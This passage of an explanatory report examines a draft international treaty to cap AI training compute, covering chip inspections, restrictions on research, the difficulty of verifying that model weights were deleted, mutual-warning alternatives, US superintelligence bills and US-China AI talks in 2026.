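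The cap would be hardest to enforce on existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government that kept 1,000 of these in an unmarked building could exceed the cap in 23 days. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print them.

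Under the draft, a party that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. However, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, a power the Chemical Weapons Convention does not give an accused state. The two leading AI powers would therefore have to rely on their own intelligence about each other, which the draft encourages them to gather.

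At a declared site, inspectors must tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Training needs very fast connections between chips, so linking them with slow cables would make large training runs impractical but still allow inference. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they cannot rule out forbidden training, the chips must stay switched off.

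*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several treaty proposals and finds that they depend on automatic tools that do not yet exist at the required standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues expect these tools to take two to five years to develop and propose resident inspectors in the meantime. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether ordinary consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations.

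### Why the draft also restricts research

A cap on computation loses its force as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the cap. The margin lasts

ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

after which a legal run would produce the same model. The limit on small clusters weakens too. Sixteen chips would need 400 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but a patient cheat could wait five and a half years for better methods and then train for about 11 months.

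Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery of that size would reduce the hundredfold margin to fourteenfold and leave about two and a half years. Governments could lower the cap in response, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they concluded that the treaty must slow the research itself.

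The arms control treaties in force mostly leave research alone, and the ABM negotiators chose field testing as their threshold because other countries could observe it. A large training run may also be observable, since it occupies a big installation for weeks, but an experiment on a new training method may not be. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, while the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

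Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. For finding secret projects, he most trusts informants and ordinary intelligence work, and he suggests paying informants and offering asylum to their families. For known AI companies, he favours software that reads all their code and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors need not see trade secrets. A third approach is to have inspectors at large computing clusters reject any technique they do not recognise, since a team that developed a new method in secret would want large computers to exploit it. This would not stop a state with a large secret data centre, which Scher calls the hardest problem.

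The people who matter for frontier AI are few enough to monitor. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the four-year margin to about forty years. This is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. AI systems may also take over much of the work. Scher notes that they are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, so a secret project might eventually need only chips.

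### Why a ban on possessing a model is hard to verify

Inspectors can check whether any of the material for warheads is missing, as the IAEA did after South Africa gave up its bombs. This method doesn't work for model weights, because they can be copied without using up any material, so a hidden copy leaves no shortfall. A copy is also small. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

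Deletion is just as hard to demonstrate, because destroying one copy of a model does not eliminate any others. When the Soviet Union destroyed a missile in front of American inspectors, that missile was gone. But suppose Arvia agrees to give up a dangerous model and lets Belland's inspectors watch technicians wipe every disk in the data centre. The inspectors can confirm that those disks are empty, but they cannot know whether an officer took a copy home the week before, and Arvia's government may not know either.

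This may explain why the draft contains no general ban on possessing models. People could keep running existing models, including those with published weights, because no government can recall published weights. The draft controls the chips instead. This approach resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows enrichment under inspection.

Controlling the chips becomes much harder once a model is dangerous to run as well as to train. Inference takes far fewer chips than a large training run, so the state would need a smaller hidden site. Inspectors would also have to know what people were asking the model to do. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, but notes that the nearest precedent, the locks that publishers put on digital films and music, has a poor record. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that governments must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.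 They add that nobody can predict which run will produce one, so the cap should be low.

The argument is strong, but it depends on acting early. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, which made monitoring inference less urgent. Anthropic says its models now write most of the code it adopts. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive rules on inference than the 2025 draft contains, and a cap on training would not remove any dangerous model that already exists.

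### The objections

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would deprive the world of whatever future AI might have achieved in medicine, science and industry. They would keep existing models in service and exempt specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars and medical technology, but they would give up more capable general models for perhaps decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risk that governments tolerate from nuclear plants. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to surpass people at all tasks. The other 62 per cent gave a lower figure, so the case for the treaty depends heavily on which estimate a government believes.

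Monitoring would also expose secrets. Inspectors who check whether a cluster is training a model may learn which military programmes share it and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between monitoring and secrecy in older arms control. The draft would allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, which would protect secrets but leave the weakest checks at the sites best suited to cheating.

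Restricting research is more unusual. Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the only way to keep the cap meaningful. They point out that since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and that biologists agreed in 1975 to forgo some experiments on recombinant DNA. But nuclear designers were a small group, mostly in government service, whereas people publish AI research openly and apply it almost everywhere. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression, though he and his colleagues argue that unrestricted development might put superintelligence under the control of a handful of people, which would threaten freedom more. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon.

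Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Some recent models become more capable by working longer on each question, which does not add to their training computation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but consider computation the only available substitute. Their draft lets the head of the technical body make emergency changes to the thresholds that take effect immediately and last up to 30 days. The parties to the chemical treaty took far longer to list the Novichok agents.

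States outside the treaty could keep developing the AI systems it bans. The draft would first deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions. As a last resort, it authorises sabotage or military attacks on their data centres and calls on other parties not to treat these as provocation. An attack could work against a small country with one large site, but attacking the United States or China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, would risk a war between nuclear powers. Attacks can also make monitoring harder, as inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium after the strikes there than before.

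### Mutual warning without a cap

A less demanding treaty would allow development but require rivals to disclose it to each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would prohibit undeclared runs above that size but would not limit how large declared runs could be. Each country would then be less likely to be surprised by a sudden advance in the other's AI capabilities.

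Such a bargain suits countries that expect any lead to be small and temporary. A government that thinks a lead in AI could be permanent has little reason to warn its rival, and Daley concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest.

Daley also thinks that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Suppose Arvia fears espionage and limits the records it hands over. Belland is then less certain that Arvia is complying, and opponents of the treaty in Belland's parliament demand more access, which makes Arvia more afraid. AI can speed up this cycle, because software that spots a hidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking data. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree, partly for this reason, and the treaty they signed left underground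 tests legal.

He proposes that inspectors learn only whether the state is complying, through channels that the state can audit. He admits that it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined government. Warning also has to arrive during training, because a system that finds an illegal run only after somebody has copied the model provides, in his words, "information, not a warning".

States could adopt the two treaties in sequence. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their ban, in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs at an early stage. A warning treaty would give both sides practice at monitoring and a count of each other's chips. But training runs would keep growing in the meantime, and one might produce the model that a later cap was meant to prevent.

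### Calls to prohibit or slow development

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, does not explain how to enforce the ban.

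In 2026 more people began to speak of "pacing" AI development, which implies slowing it down without stopping it. An open letter that July was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November he outlined legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more powerful one.

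Amodei called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that it would forgo great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The 90-day waiting period would slow the cycle in which AI improves AI, but the model would still exist during the wait, and thieves could copy its weights. Amodei's rules would apply earlier than a ban on release because they cover training and internal use, but they would permit any training run that passed the assessment.

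US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. The bill would also ban acquiring and distributing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would therefore cover nearly every stage that the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and enforcing it would raise the problem of proving that no copies survived.

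The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until the agency had staff and rules. The House version generally defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Both versions remained in committee in late 2026. Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

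An American law would bind only people and companies under American jurisdiction. The bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models at home and promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

The United States and China nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said its aims were for the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and alert each other to serious incidents through a direct channel (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China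 must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). His list did not include any limit on training, or even the advance notice of large training runs that Daley proposes.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency said only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
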